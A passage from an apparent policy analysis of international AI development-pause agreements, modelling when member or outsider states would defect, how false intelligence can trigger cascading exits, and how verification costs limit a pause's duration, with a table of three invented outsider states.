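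The formula treats staying as a single decision, but a real government can wait, gather intelligence and leave when it sees a clear threat. This makes staying safer than the formula suggests, as long as the warning comes early enough. Members can also sabotage the outsider or restart a limited programme of their own without abandoning the agreement. However, a risk of 3% a year adds up to more than 30% after about twelve years, which is a problem for an agreement meant to last for decades. The formula's values are also guesses, and *R* has to include the chance that the outsider wins the open race too.

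### Fear of an outsider that cannot succeed

A member decides whether to leave based on its estimate of *q*, which can be wrong. An outsider with too few chips to overtake anyone can still break up an agreement if members believe it has more than it does.

Suppose three members of an agreement each see a 15% chance that somebody will overtake those who hold off training. One will leave if its estimate passes 20%, another at 30% and the third at 40%. A false report of a hidden data centre raises all three estimates to 21%, so the first member leaves and begins training. That adds 10 points to the others' estimates, bringing them to 31%, and the second member leaves. Its training raises the third member's estimate to 41%, so that member leaves too. The false report added only 6 of the 26 points by which the estimate rose, and withdrawing it would not stop the training that the departures set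 off.

Governments have made costly mistakes of this kind. In the late 1950s American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the United States had already expanded its own missile programme.

The MIRI team accepts that members with their own chips might abandon the agreement if they were not certain they could stop an outside project. They could do so even if all of them would be better off staying. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, identifies circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that they have a collective interest in avoiding. Inspections that show a suspected outsider has no such project can therefore be as valuable to an agreement as inspections that uncover one.

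### Models with only two countries

Recent models of AI agreements describe when two rivals would keep a promise to each other, and leave out third parties. Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the simplest test in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They value cooperation at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and either losing or catastrophe at 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%.

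By this test, a weak state with a 5% chance of winning should cooperate, since cheating is worth only about 0.07 to it. But the test assumes that the rival starts racing as soon as it detects the cheating, and that both states do equally well under the agreement. A holdout might hope that the members would keep restraining themselves and value membership at much less than 1.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) examines when self-interest favours a moratorium. In its model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. The result depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win.

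Under the paper's formulas, a state must fear catastrophe far more to keep pausing when its rival races than when its rival also pauses. In an example with two equal states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and little technical uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), each state prefers to pause beside a pausing rival if it judges catastrophe to be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9 times. An outsider as strong as the members could therefore end a pause that they would otherwise have kept.

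Most outsiders are much weaker. Under the formulas, a member that would win 95% of races on equal terms should keep pausing even if a catastrophe would do it no harm, because it would still win about 81% of the time. The outsider should race unless it considers a catastrophe more than about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, since racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", and it is the closest their model comes to a determined outsider. It fits a short pause better than a halt of decades, because the pausing state remains in the race and keeps most of its lead.

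Roussel and colleagues justify using two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated in a few places. They expect that adding players would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is rational.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) adds time and the cost of verification to the analysis. In Gan's scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind it both pause for 36 months while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have far more compute, although the visible gap between the two would be unchanged.

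The leader therefore has less and less time to notice cheating and respond. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2, so a 32% chance of detection is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. Keeping that chance of detection as the time shrinks takes more monitoring, and each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. The cost exceeds that limit once the follower could catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9 of the pause. If both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

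These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. But an outsider that overtakes a paused member has not necessarily won. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months after the follower broke away would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6.

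Gan does not model a third country, but his simpler catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how long one would need to catch up. The catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the share of the gap that a follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the initial ratio of that learning to its own research. A follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up has a *u* of about 3.9 and a *δ* of about 13%. An outsider that started from the same gap with a tenth of the follower's own research speed would need about 28 months, which is less than the 36-month pause. Most states would probably take longer, because they start further behind and need chips to use what they learn.

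In Gan's game, each country complies partly because the other would restart its own programme if it detected cheating. But if the United States and China restarted in response to an outsider, they would end their agreement even though both had kept it.

### Three invented outsiders

The table applies the argument to three imaginary states, using invented percentages. "Enough compute" means enough to overtake the members. Multiplying each state's three chances gives the *q* in the threshold formula.

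| Outsider | Stays out and tries | Gets enough compute | Members fail to stop it | Overtakes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich host state with 200,000 imported H100s | 40% | 90% | 30% | 10.8% |
| Supplier state with a chokepoint and 5,000 H100s | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear-armed state with 3,000 H100s | 70% | 10% | 80% | 5.6% |

The rich host has enough chips to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months, if they could work as one cluster at 40% of their peak speed. But its data centres are easy to see, it needs foreign spare parts and engineers, and it has a lot of trade to lose. Members have a good chance of stopping it if they act early. Their worst mistake would be to let it import the chips before asking it to join the agreement.

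The supplier state makes a machine that every advanced chip factory needs, but it can't make chips without other countries' help. It would take about 19 months to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run on the chips it has. The four-premise argument fits this state badly, because it can do more harm by withholding its machines than by racing. If it also owned a working chip factory, as Taiwan does, it would be much more likely to get enough compute while its supplies lasted.

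The nuclear-armed state is the most likely to refuse and the hardest to stop by force. It would need more than two and a half years to complete the same 10^26 run, so at first it is a danger mainly because members can't see what it is doing. A rumour that it had smuggled in 50,000 chips would be hard to disprove, and its government might encourage the rumour to gain bargaining power.

None of the three reaches the 30% threshold alone. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%, and two more hosts like the first would raise it to about 35%. A single state could also pass the threshold over time as algorithms improve. If better algorithms raised the nuclear-armed state's chance of having enough compute from 10% to 60%, its chance of overtaking the members would reach 34%, even if it acquired no new chips.
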